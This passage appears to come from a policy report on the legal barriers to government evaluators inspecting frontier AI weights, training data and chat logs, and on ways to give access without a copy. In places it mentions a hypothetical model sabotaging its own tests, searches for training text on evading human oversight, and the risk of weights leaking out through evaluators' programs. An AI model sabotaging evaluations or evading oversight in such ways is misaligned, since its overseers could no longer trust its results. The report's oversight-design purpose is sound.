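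The GDPR binds American developers with European users, though not CAISI itself. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign authority does not by itself justify handing over Europeans' data. The developer would need an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, or another ground for the transfer. Most developers would find it simpler to leave European users' conversations out of anything they show CAISI.

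### American privacy law

The US Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies and protects American citizens and permanent residents. Most of its duties apply to a "system of records", a group of files from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), which concerned a NIST grant programme, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the agency must actually retrieve information this way, not merely be able to. CAISI could therefore search a copied dataset for passages about evading human oversight without creating a system of records. If its staff regularly looked up authors by name, CAISI would have to publish a notice describing the system and obey limits on sharing the records.

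The act's rule on political activity is harder to avoid. An agency may not keep a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as a political post under the author's name, unless a statute expressly authorises it, that person agrees, or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), the same appeals court applied this rule to material outside any system of records. CAISI does not enforce the law, and no statute authorises it to collect political posts, so copying a large crawl of the web onto government computers would carry a real legal risk. CAISI could argue that Congress was concerned about files on particular people, not a billion unsorted pages. No court appears to have considered that argument for an AI dataset.

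Chatbot conversations also raise questions under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what companies that carry, store or process the public's communications may disclose. A covered company may not voluntarily give anyone the contents of users' messages unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent or a life-threatening emergency. It may give other user records, such as login times, to a private evaluator but not to an American government agency such as CAISI, even if both are doing the same work.

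Congress wrote the act long before chatbots existed, and it is unclear how far it covers them. A company could argue that it is the intended recipient of the messages users send to its chatbot, and so may disclose them. The rule for storage and processing services also protects only messages that the provider holds solely to provide those services and has no permission to use for anything else. If the terms of service let the company train on conversations, that protection may not apply. A cautious company would still hesitate to rely on either argument, because its users could sue if it was wrong.

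An agency can compel disclosure of messages, usually with a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime. A routine safety audit doesn't investigate a suspected crime, so it wouldn't meet that standard. Letting an official read messages on the company's own servers probably counts as disclosure too. A company could ask users to consent to such disclosure when they agree to let it train on their conversations. It could also search the conversations itself and give CAISI only a count, such as 40 in a million containing a certain instruction.

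### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest court fight over chat logs arose from a copyright case in which The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to train models. To see how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles, the newspapers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later agreed to 20 million. In October 2025 they asked for all 20 million. OpenAI refused, and a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over the conversations after removing details that identified users.

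OpenAI (2025) argued in a December brief that removing names and numbers still leaves a great deal of private information, such as a user's finances or immigration status. It offered to search the sample of 20 million conversations and produce only those connected with the newspapers' work. The newspapers themselves estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, had a particular connection to their claims. OpenAI also pointed out that the New York Times had kept its own staff's chat logs out of the case.

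Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found that the small sample size, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order adequately protected those interests. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. He also let stand the rejection of OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

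The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI could have given the same logs to CAISI, because the company's brief relied on the rules of civil procedure and did not cite the Stored Communications Act. Users also have more to fear from officials than from a newspaper's lawyers, for example if they confessed to tax fraud in a conversation. An agreement that let evaluators read conversations would need to forbid them from passing such details to other agencies, with a narrow exception for threats to life.

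An audit can also conflict with a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have erased, including some that users had asked it to delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) reports that the parties later agreed to end the ongoing preservation duty as of September 26, although OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved. An evaluator that wanted a dataset kept unchanged for a year would put the company in a similar position.

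### Copyright

An evaluator who copies a training dataset copies every book, article and photograph in it. Copyright law generally gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and a developer cannot give the evaluator rights it does not have. Searching the data where it is already stored creates far fewer new copies, most of them temporary.

In the United States, CAISI's main defence would be fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the type of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. The purpose and market effect strongly favour the government, because an auditor who searches a million novels for text that might teach a model to deceive is not offering a substitute for the novels. But the Justice Department advised in 1999 that government copying is not automatically fair use. The origin of the copies may also matter. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a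 federal judge in California held that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The newspapers' case has not yet settled the question for OpenAI, whose *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists filings as late as October 2026.

If fair use fails, 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b) lets the copyright owner sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but the owner cannot get an injunction to stop the audit. The same rule applies when a private laboratory copies works for the government with the government's authorisation or consent. If the owner registered the copyright in time, compensation can include the minimum statutory damages of $750 per work. A dataset with 200,000 registered books could cost the government at least $150 million, fifteen times CAISI's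 annual budget. The Treasury's fund for court judgments would normally pay, but few agency lawyers would approve the copying on that basis.

British law has a more specific exception in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. AISI's audits would probably qualify as research. Lawful access is less certain if the developer took the books from a pirate site. AISI also could not give its copies to CAISI without the owners' permission. Another exception covers acts that Parliament has specifically authorised, and it would help if a statute gave AISI the power to inspect datasets. If no exception applied, owners could sue the government for damages, but British courts do not grant injunctions against the Crown in ordinary civil cases.

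EU copyright law lets member states allow copying for public security or for the proper conduct of administrative proceedings. An AI Office investigation looks like an administrative proceeding, but the exception is optional and its scope varies by country. The EU's 2019 copyright directive also permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. Many publishers now reserve it to stop AI developers from copying their works, and an evaluator relying on this exception would also have to respect those reservations.

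### Data licences

Developers buy some of their data from newspapers, image libraries and companies that hire people to rate a model's answers. The contracts are mostly private, but data licences commonly restrict what the buyer may do with the material and who may see it. A licence that allows a company to use an archive "for training and evaluating its models" might cover an outside evaluator working on the company's behalf, but it would be hard to read as permission to copy the archive to a government computer.

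Breach of contract is mainly a risk for the developer, since the evaluator never signed the licence. Under English law, however, someone who knowingly persuades a company to break a contract can be liable, and American states have similar rules. Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, often after notice to the other side. As with the GDPR, a developer therefore takes less legal risk by obeying an order from the AI Office than by agreeing to a request from AISI.

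Developers could avoid most of these disputes by adding a sentence to new licences that allows government safety evaluators to inspect the data in confidence. Older licences would need an amendment, and a publisher that is suing AI companies may not agree to one. A developer that wanted to avoid an audit could also use its licences as an excuse. An evaluator should therefore ask which clause forbids access and whether the developer has asked the publisher to waive it.

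### Illegal images and documents

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to over five billion images, included links to more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used the list to train image generators. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of the suspected images. LAION, the German nonprofit that published the list, took it offline and released a cleaned version the following year. LAION had distributed only links, but a developer that downloaded the images could have unknowingly stored the illegal ones. An evaluator who accepted a copy of that developer's dataset would have received them too.

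American law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images, or to knowingly access them with intent to view them. It has no exception for AI safety research. An evaluator who did not know the dataset contained such an image would lack the necessary knowledge, but this protection weakens once someone raises a warning. A narrow defence covers a person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, so it would not help with a dataset that contained hundreds. Online services get some legal protection while they report images to the national clearinghouse and preserve them for investigators, but this does not extend to a visiting official from CAISI.

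AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* slightly overstates the rule when it describes creating or possessing such material as currently illegal "in all contexts". English law accepts a "legitimate reason" as a defence to possession, and it has exceptions for criminal investigations and the intelligence agencies. But in *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court told judges to treat claims of research with scepticism and to ask whether a genuine researcher had any alternative. An evaluator who could have asked the developer to remove the images first plainly had an alternative. English courts also treat copying or downloading an image as "making" it, and the legitimate-reason defence does not apply to that offence.

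Possessing written material can also be a crime. The Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence in Britain to possess a document that gives advice on sexually abusing children. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist unless the holder has a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. A large crawl of the web may well contain both types of document, so these laws also affect audits of models that only handle text.

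### Britain's new defence for authorised testers

Britain has begun to create an exception for testing AI models, but it probably does not cover training data. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including possession of child abuse images, extreme pornography and abuse manuals. The section came into force on June 29, 2026, but testers have no defence under it until ministers make the regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers do not appear to have made any yet.

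The Home Office said in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that the power was needed because companies were either legally barred from testing whether their models could produce such images or took a significant legal risk by doing so, and they could not check whether their safeguards worked. The memorandum confirms that ministers could authorise staff in any government department, which would include AISI. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says testers could also include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online.

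Authorisation would come with conditions, fees and possibly fines for breaking the rules. In the House of Lords, the minister promised "rigorous oversight" and strict safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). AISI is helping the Home Office design the safeguards, which are meant to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

The act's definition of testing creates a problem for training-data audits. It covers tests of whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. Asking a model for an illegal image fits this definition, but searching a dataset for illegal images examines the data, not the technology. A lawyer could argue that the search is "in connection with" a test of the model trained on the data, but an evaluator would be unwise to risk prosecution on that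 argument. Ministers could not easily fix this in the regulations because the act defines the activities they may authorise, so Parliament would probably have to amend the act.

The same act creates a new offence of possessing an AI model made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not in force in August 2026. It is one of the few cases in which holding the weights themselves could be illegal. According to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the government is targeting offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not ordinary developers. The offence has defences for the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, but not for AISI. To study such a model, AISI would need authorisation as a tester or would have to show that it was helping to prevent or investigate crime.

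For now, the safest course is for the developer to screen its data and report illegal images to the proper authorities before any evaluator opens the dataset. Screening is imperfect, and AISI lists reliable detection of abuse images in training data as an unsolved technical problem. The developer should also record how much it removed, since the cleaned dataset no longer exactly matches the one used to train the model.

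### How copyright plaintiffs inspect training data

Copyright suits have already made AI companies open their training data to their opponents in court. The most detailed public example is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). OpenAI and the newspapers suing it negotiated the protocol, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved it in October 2024.

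| Matter | Terms for inspecting OpenAI's training data |
|---|---|
| Place | A secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another site it chooses, with a laptop connected only to the computer that holds the data |
| Time | Business hours, with five days' notice; automated searches can run day and night |
| People | Lawyers and experts who have signed a nondisclosure agreement; the newspapers name them five business days ahead, and they show identification and sign a daily log |
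| Tools | OpenAI supplies search software; the newspapers can add their own with seven days' notice, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse |
| Notes | Inspectors may record statistics, file names and categories of files, but may not copy the data into their notes |
| Copies | Inspectors can request limited excerpts for court papers; OpenAI has seven business days to supply them or object |
| Supervision | OpenAI may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying, and must provide a private room nearby |

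In the same case, the *Stipulated order re training data inspection protocol* (2025) sets nearly identical terms for Microsoft's data. In San Francisco, where authors are also suing OpenAI, a magistrate judge adopted a protocol with a secure room and a computer isolated from the internet, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025) describes an alternative to secure rooms, an order that made a developer produce a training dataset under a sealed security protocol.

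A government auditor could do useful work on the terms OpenAI has already accepted for its opponents in court, and OpenAI can hardly call those terms impossible. CAISI could bring a program that searches for documents about evading human oversight, run it over the whole dataset for several nights, and leave with the number of matches and the file names. If the program found 40 such documents, CAISI could request copies of five for a confidential annex to its report. CAISI would then hold very little copyrighted work, and a rival's FOIA request would uncover few secrets in its notes.

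The terms would need some changes for an audit. Seven days' notice for new software is tolerable in a lawsuit that lasts years, but too long for a short test before a model's release. A newspaper can search for its own articles, but an auditor looking for the cause of a strange behaviour may need several attempts to find the right search terms, so it would need permission to revise its programs on the spot. Because the developer approves the software, it can also learn what the auditor is looking for. An agreement could require the developer to freeze and fingerprint the dataset beforehand, so that anyone could detect later changes.

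An auditor working on the developer's machines also risks losing its work, as the newspapers did in November 2024. OpenAI had given them two virtual machines (simulated computers running on its servers), and their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data since the start of the month, according to Austin (2024). On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without its original folder structure, so the newspapers had to repeat much of the work. The newspapers' lawyers reported the loss to the judge in a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, but did not accuse OpenAI of acting deliberately. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. An auditor can guard against such losses by copying its programs and statistics to its own machines at the end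 of each day.

A secure room mainly prevents copying, so it does little to satisfy European privacy law or the Stored Communications Act, which also restrict what an official may read. The developer would still have to withhold any conversations it has no right to disclose.

The newspapers could also ask a judge to settle disputes. If OpenAI objected to a request for excerpts, the two sides had three business days to discuss it before the newspapers could go to court. Unlike the Commission, CAISI and AISI cannot fine a company that obstructs them, so their agreements with developers should name an independent expert who can decide within a few days whether a search or an excerpt is reasonable.

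## Ways to give access without handing over a copy

The newspapers suing OpenAI searched its training data without taking it away, and a government evaluator can work in a similar way. It has at least five options. It can take its own copy of the material, send staff to the developer's offices, or connect to the developer's servers from its own. It can also run a test in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that releases only the results both sides have agreed on, or design a test for the developer to run. An evaluator that takes less material faces fewer of the legal rules on holding it, but usually has to rely more on the developer's honesty. In particular, it needs some way to check that the model it tests is the one the company's customers and staff use.

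### Government custody

Under custody, the developer delivers the weights in encrypted form and government staff install them on a machine the agency runs. The agency then holds the weights, questions, activations and logs, and the developer learns only what the agency tells it. Evaluators can try any experiment without asking permission or revealing what they suspect.

In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientific and national security research. The project showed that a leading developer will put a closed model on a government machine, though the laboratory wanted to use the model rather than evaluate it. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and has guarded secrets since 1943, and CAISI could hardly offer the same protection. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 ways to steal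 weights, and every extra site that stores a copy needs a defence against them.

A developer that hands over a file of weights can still withhold the training data, the earlier checkpoints, and the filters that surround the model in the public product. It can also withhold the help of engineers who know how to run the model well, and a badly configured model may look less capable than it is.

To check that it has the right model, the agency can compute a hash of the file, a short string that changes if even one weight changes. A matching hash from the company's public servers would show that the two files are the same, but the agency has to trust the company to report it. Companies also often compress a model to serve it more cheaply, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. The agency can instead compare how the two models behave. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical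 test for this and applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. An evaluator with custody can run this test on a closed model because it has a reference copy to compare with the public product.

### Work at the developer's site

On-site evaluators work on the developer's computers in its offices, and the developer checks what they take away. The developer keeps all the material, can log every command, and can withhold material by not giving an evaluator's account permission to open it. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site access the preferred format, though "currently unfeasible", but by November 2026 two leading developers had agreed to it.

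On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement that its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The company argues that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it cannot publish everything, and outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

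OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, details its arrangement with the company in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff may use a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one that the company uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They may also study some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves each team member beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

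Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it finds in December that an unreleased model sabotages its own tests, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will learn of it from the unredacted report, but the public will not. A government agency that accepted the same clause should at least reserve the right to warn other agencies.

Apollo Research's access goes further in one respect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering Apollo selected checkpoints and "relevant training data", so a developer can evidently give access to some of its data for alignment work. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other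 evidence, such as the system's logs, before reporting the gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Critics told NPR that these limits defeat much of the purpose. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A government inspector would have good reason to reject the rule on unapproved employees, because it would expose anyone who wanted to report a problem in confidence.

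The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement is evidence that outsiders can do white-box work on a closed model, but weaker evidence that they can do it independently.

Site visits are a good way to check a model's identity. Evaluators can watch an engineer compute the model's hash on a server that handles customers' requests, then compare it with the hash of the model they tested. They can do this only if their permission covers those servers.

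### What METR could and could not publish

METR's 2026 reviews provide the best evidence of how access terms affect what the public learns. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

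Anthropic could have vetoed the whole October review, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report, without the new employee-like access. METR changed only minor wording and a point of method in response to Anthropic's comments. In the published text, the reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could also reveal that examples missing from the public version had lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring, but not what the examples were.

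The November assessment drew on much deeper access, but far more of it was redacted. From mid-August to late October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, and they conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

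METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) published its main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as the assessment put it (quoted in Brinsa).

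METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

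The subject of each report seems to have affected what Anthropic removed more than the contract did. Anthropic could veto the October review but left its harsh judgment about misalignment intact, while it cut heavily from an assessment full of figures that a competitor would want. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that alignment findings may survive a company's review better than measurements of its research speed. They also show that a narrowly worded redaction clause can still let a company remove most of the evidence.

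METR is a private organization, so FOIA does not normally apply to its files. If CAISI's own staff had saved Anthropic's figures on a government computer, CAISI would have needed Exemption 4 to withhold them.

### Remote white-box access

With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends programs to run there. A program might record the activations in one layer, suppress a pattern, and let the model finish its answer. The server then returns the results. Researchers already study models with public weights this way through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that Northeastern University leads with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Theft is not a concern there because anyone can download the models. The developer of a closed model would have to check what each program sends back, since a dishonest user could write one that returned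 the weights a few at a time.

A simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file of weights would take 23 days to download, while the text of 1,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would take about eight seconds. The full activations from those conversations could come to 2.6 terabytes, more than the weights, so evaluators would have to analyse them on the developer's servers and download only their findings.

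The developer can log every program the evaluator runs and learn from the logs what the evaluator suspects. The European Commission can order a company to switch off some of this logging, but CAISI and AISI would have to negotiate for that. The developer also controls which model the evaluator is connected to. The evaluator can ask for the model's hash and compare its outputs with those of the public product, but it cannot inspect the servers.

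Remote access also creates a login that someone can steal. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. A login that let its holder alter a closed model's activations would be much more valuable, so a developer could reasonably insist that it work only from named machines and expire when the test ends.

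### The RUSI framework

RUSI, the British defence think tank, published a framework for such precautions in May 2026. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew it up with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and government officials. It has seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model
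- manipulation of the model itself
- bypassing of its safety controls
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the test should have ended

The framework uses a matrix to rate how serious each risk is for each kind of access. It then lists technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assigns responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

Hurel and colleagues argue against treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous. Someone who sees only outputs can collect enough of them to train an imitation, and a login with few privileges can be the first step towards one with more. They recommend matching the safeguards to the particular test instead of refusing deeper access altogether. That is sensible, but the project, which Google supported, developed its framework through workshops rather than field trials, and they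 acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

The paper also excludes access by government regulators, so an agency that adopted the framework would have to add rules on public records, classified questions and staff nationality. It would also need to define its terms, because Hurel and colleagues borrow the AL1 to AL3 scale from Charnock and colleagues but include full weights and training data in AL3, which the original does not. An agreement that promised "AL3 access" could therefore leave it unclear whether the agency would get them.

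### Secure enclaves

An enclave lets a developer and an evaluator who distrust each other run a test without revealing the model's weights to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. They first agree on a program and on what it may release, such as a score. A processor loads the program into a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor then issues an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. After both parties check the attestation, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

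AISI and Anthropic tried this in a pilot with OpenMined, the nonprofit that later signed a CRADA with CAISI. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and a secret test. The procedure worked on Nvidia's AI chips, but no confidential material was at risk. NIST does not appear to have published results from CAISI's agreement with OpenMined.

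Academic work also suggests that outsiders can test a model without receiving a copy. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 in a prototype that lets outsiders verify which model produced a score. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent, so speed is not a serious objection. But both projects used models with public weights.

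An enclave's hardware protections can be broken. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that a device costing less than $1,000 could read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations, and could then fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer hosting the enclave has. A cautious evaluator would therefore put the machine in a data centre that neither side controls.

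An enclave can prove which weights it tested by including their hash in the attestation. The company's public servers would have to issue attestations too, to prove that customers get the same model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service already uses a similar method, in which an iPhone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running published software. An AI developer could do the same with a hash of its weights, without revealing the weights.

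Enclaves suit fixed tests much better than open-ended research. An interpretability researcher often chooses the next experiment after seeing the last result. If both sides have to approve each program, a day's work can take weeks. They could approve a set of tools in advance, but that would mean looser limits on the results, which make it easier to smuggle out the weights.

### Tests that the developer runs

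The evaluator can also write the test and let the developer's staff run it. The developer keeps the weights and data, sees the questions, and sends back the results. This costs little and needs little new security, but it gives the developer the most opportunity to cheat. The developer could run the test five times and report only the best score, omit unfavorable transcripts, or test a safer version of the model than the one it sells.

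Several precautions make cheating harder. The developer can commit to a hash of the model before receiving the questions. The evaluator can send the questions only an hour before the test, watch the test over a video link, and then repeat a random 50 of 1,000 questions through an ordinary account. In the United States, lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the European Commission can fine a company for misleading answers. These penalties are better at deterring outright lies than at deterring developers from choosing favourable settings.

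Searches of training data are harder to check. A developer that reports 40 suspicious documents might have searched a copy of the data from which others had already been removed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a partial remedy in 2023. The developer records its data and saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier later repeats short stretches of the training to see whether the recorded data leads from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier would need access to both the checkpoints and the data. The three researchers tested the method on models much smaller than today's.

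### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Britain has already spent years inspecting a company's secrets on the company's premises. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010 so that Britain could check the equipment Huawei was selling to phone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. Its staff held Britain's highest security clearance and could read Huawei's confidential source code. A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect supervising itself, and from 2014 a board led by a senior GCHQ official oversaw the work.

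The inspectors found serious faults. The board's 2019 report described software for a mobile base station that contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some versions had known flaws, and an engineer who fixed one copy could easily miss the others. British officials blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

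But the inspectors could not show that the code they read was the code in Britain's networks. A phone mast runs a machine-readable file that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. The inspectors wanted to compile the source themselves and check that the result matched the file on the equipment, but Huawei's process was too complicated for them to reproduce reliably. In 2018, partly for this reason, the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. Huawei later made some progress. In 2020 the government ordered networks to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions had made the company's supply of chips unreliable.

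AI evaluators face an easier version of this problem with weights and a harder one with training data. The weights are the file that runs, so once a company has published a hash of them, an inspector can check whether the file on its servers matches. If the company runs a compressed version, the inspector can repeat the compression and compare the results. Training resembles compiling, with the data as the source and the weights as the output, but nobody can repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to check it. Even a repeat with the same data would probably produce slightly different weights. An auditor who reads every document in a dataset therefore still cannot be certain that the company trained the model on it.

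The centre also showed that an inspectorate can publish severe criticism without exposing trade secrets. In its annual reports, the board named types of fault, counted them and judged Huawei's progress, while the source code stayed in Banbury. AISI could report on a developer in the same way.

### Which legal barriers remain

The table compares how the main legal problems affect each arrangement.

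| Arrangement | Trade secrets | Freedom of information | Clearance and nationality | Training-data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government custody | Largest loss from a leak; strongest takings claim if a law compels it | The agency probably holds the weights as a record and needs an exemption to withhold them | The agency can use classified questions on approved machines with cleared staff | Rules on copying and possession apply to the agency in full |
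| Developer's site | Staff learn secrets but take few away | Covers notes and files they bring back | Classified questions need an approved site; US export rules can cover foreign staff | Few new copies, but reading personal data or messages still counts |
| Remote white-box access | As on site, plus the risk of a stolen login | Covers whatever staff save | Classified questions need approved servers; viewing from abroad can be an export | As on site; each download makes a new copy |
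| Secure enclave | Little reaches the evaluator if the hardware is sound | Covers the agency's program, questions and results | Classified questions need approved hardware; nobody has to see the weights | Can release counts instead of content; EU and British privacy law still apply |
| Developer-run test | Least exposure | Covers the agency's questions and the developer's report | Developer's staff need clearance to see classified questions | Developer already holds the data but needs a legal basis for the search |

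Several legal problems largely disappear when the government never holds a copy. An agency generally cannot release, by mistake or under FOIA, weights or training data that it has never obtained or controlled. It has no copied files that the Federal Records Act would stop it from deleting, and it avoids a copyright claim for copying 200,000 registered books. Using a program that counts suspicious documents without showing them to anyone greatly reduces the risk that an official will view an illegal image or a private message.

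Privacy law is harder to avoid. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation can share legal responsibility for processing personal data even without access to the data. The case concerned notes that Jehovah's Witnesses made while preaching door to door. An evaluator that designs a search of Europeans' chatbot conversations may be responsible for it too, even if an enclave returns only a number.

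Who runs the test can also affect what the public may read. If CAISI's staff run it and count 30 lies, the finding resembles the government's own hearing-aid results, which Exemption 4 did not cover. If the developer runs the same test and sends CAISI the count, CAISI has obtained the information from a company. The developer would then have a stronger case for withholding the count, but would still have to show that it was commercial and confidential. An agency that wants to publish should settle this in the agreement before the test.

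Officials who never receive a copy still have secrecy duties, because they can remember what they see. An evaluator who learns an unpublished training method at the developer's office must keep it secret, just as if they had read it in a government building. No access arrangement can get around an export order as broad as the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which restricted even foreigners' use of the models.

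CAISI and AISI would still need the developer's consent for any of the five arrangements. If a developer refuses even a test on its own machines, the evaluator can ask which secret the test would expose and whether an enclave would protect it.

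## Which alignment evaluations each level of access allows

An evaluator that asks for everything a developer has will face every legal barrier at once, but most tests need much less. Some alignment evaluations need only an ordinary account, others need the model's activations, and a few need material from training. If evaluators know the minimum access each test requires, they can make narrower requests, which developers will find harder to refuse.

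In January 2024, when the British and American institutes had only just begun work, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only outputs can miss failures that stronger methods would find, and often cannot explain the failures they do find. They wanted auditors to have white-box access, documentation and training data. They relied mostly on research on smaller or public models, because few people outside the companies had worked with the internals of a leading closed model.

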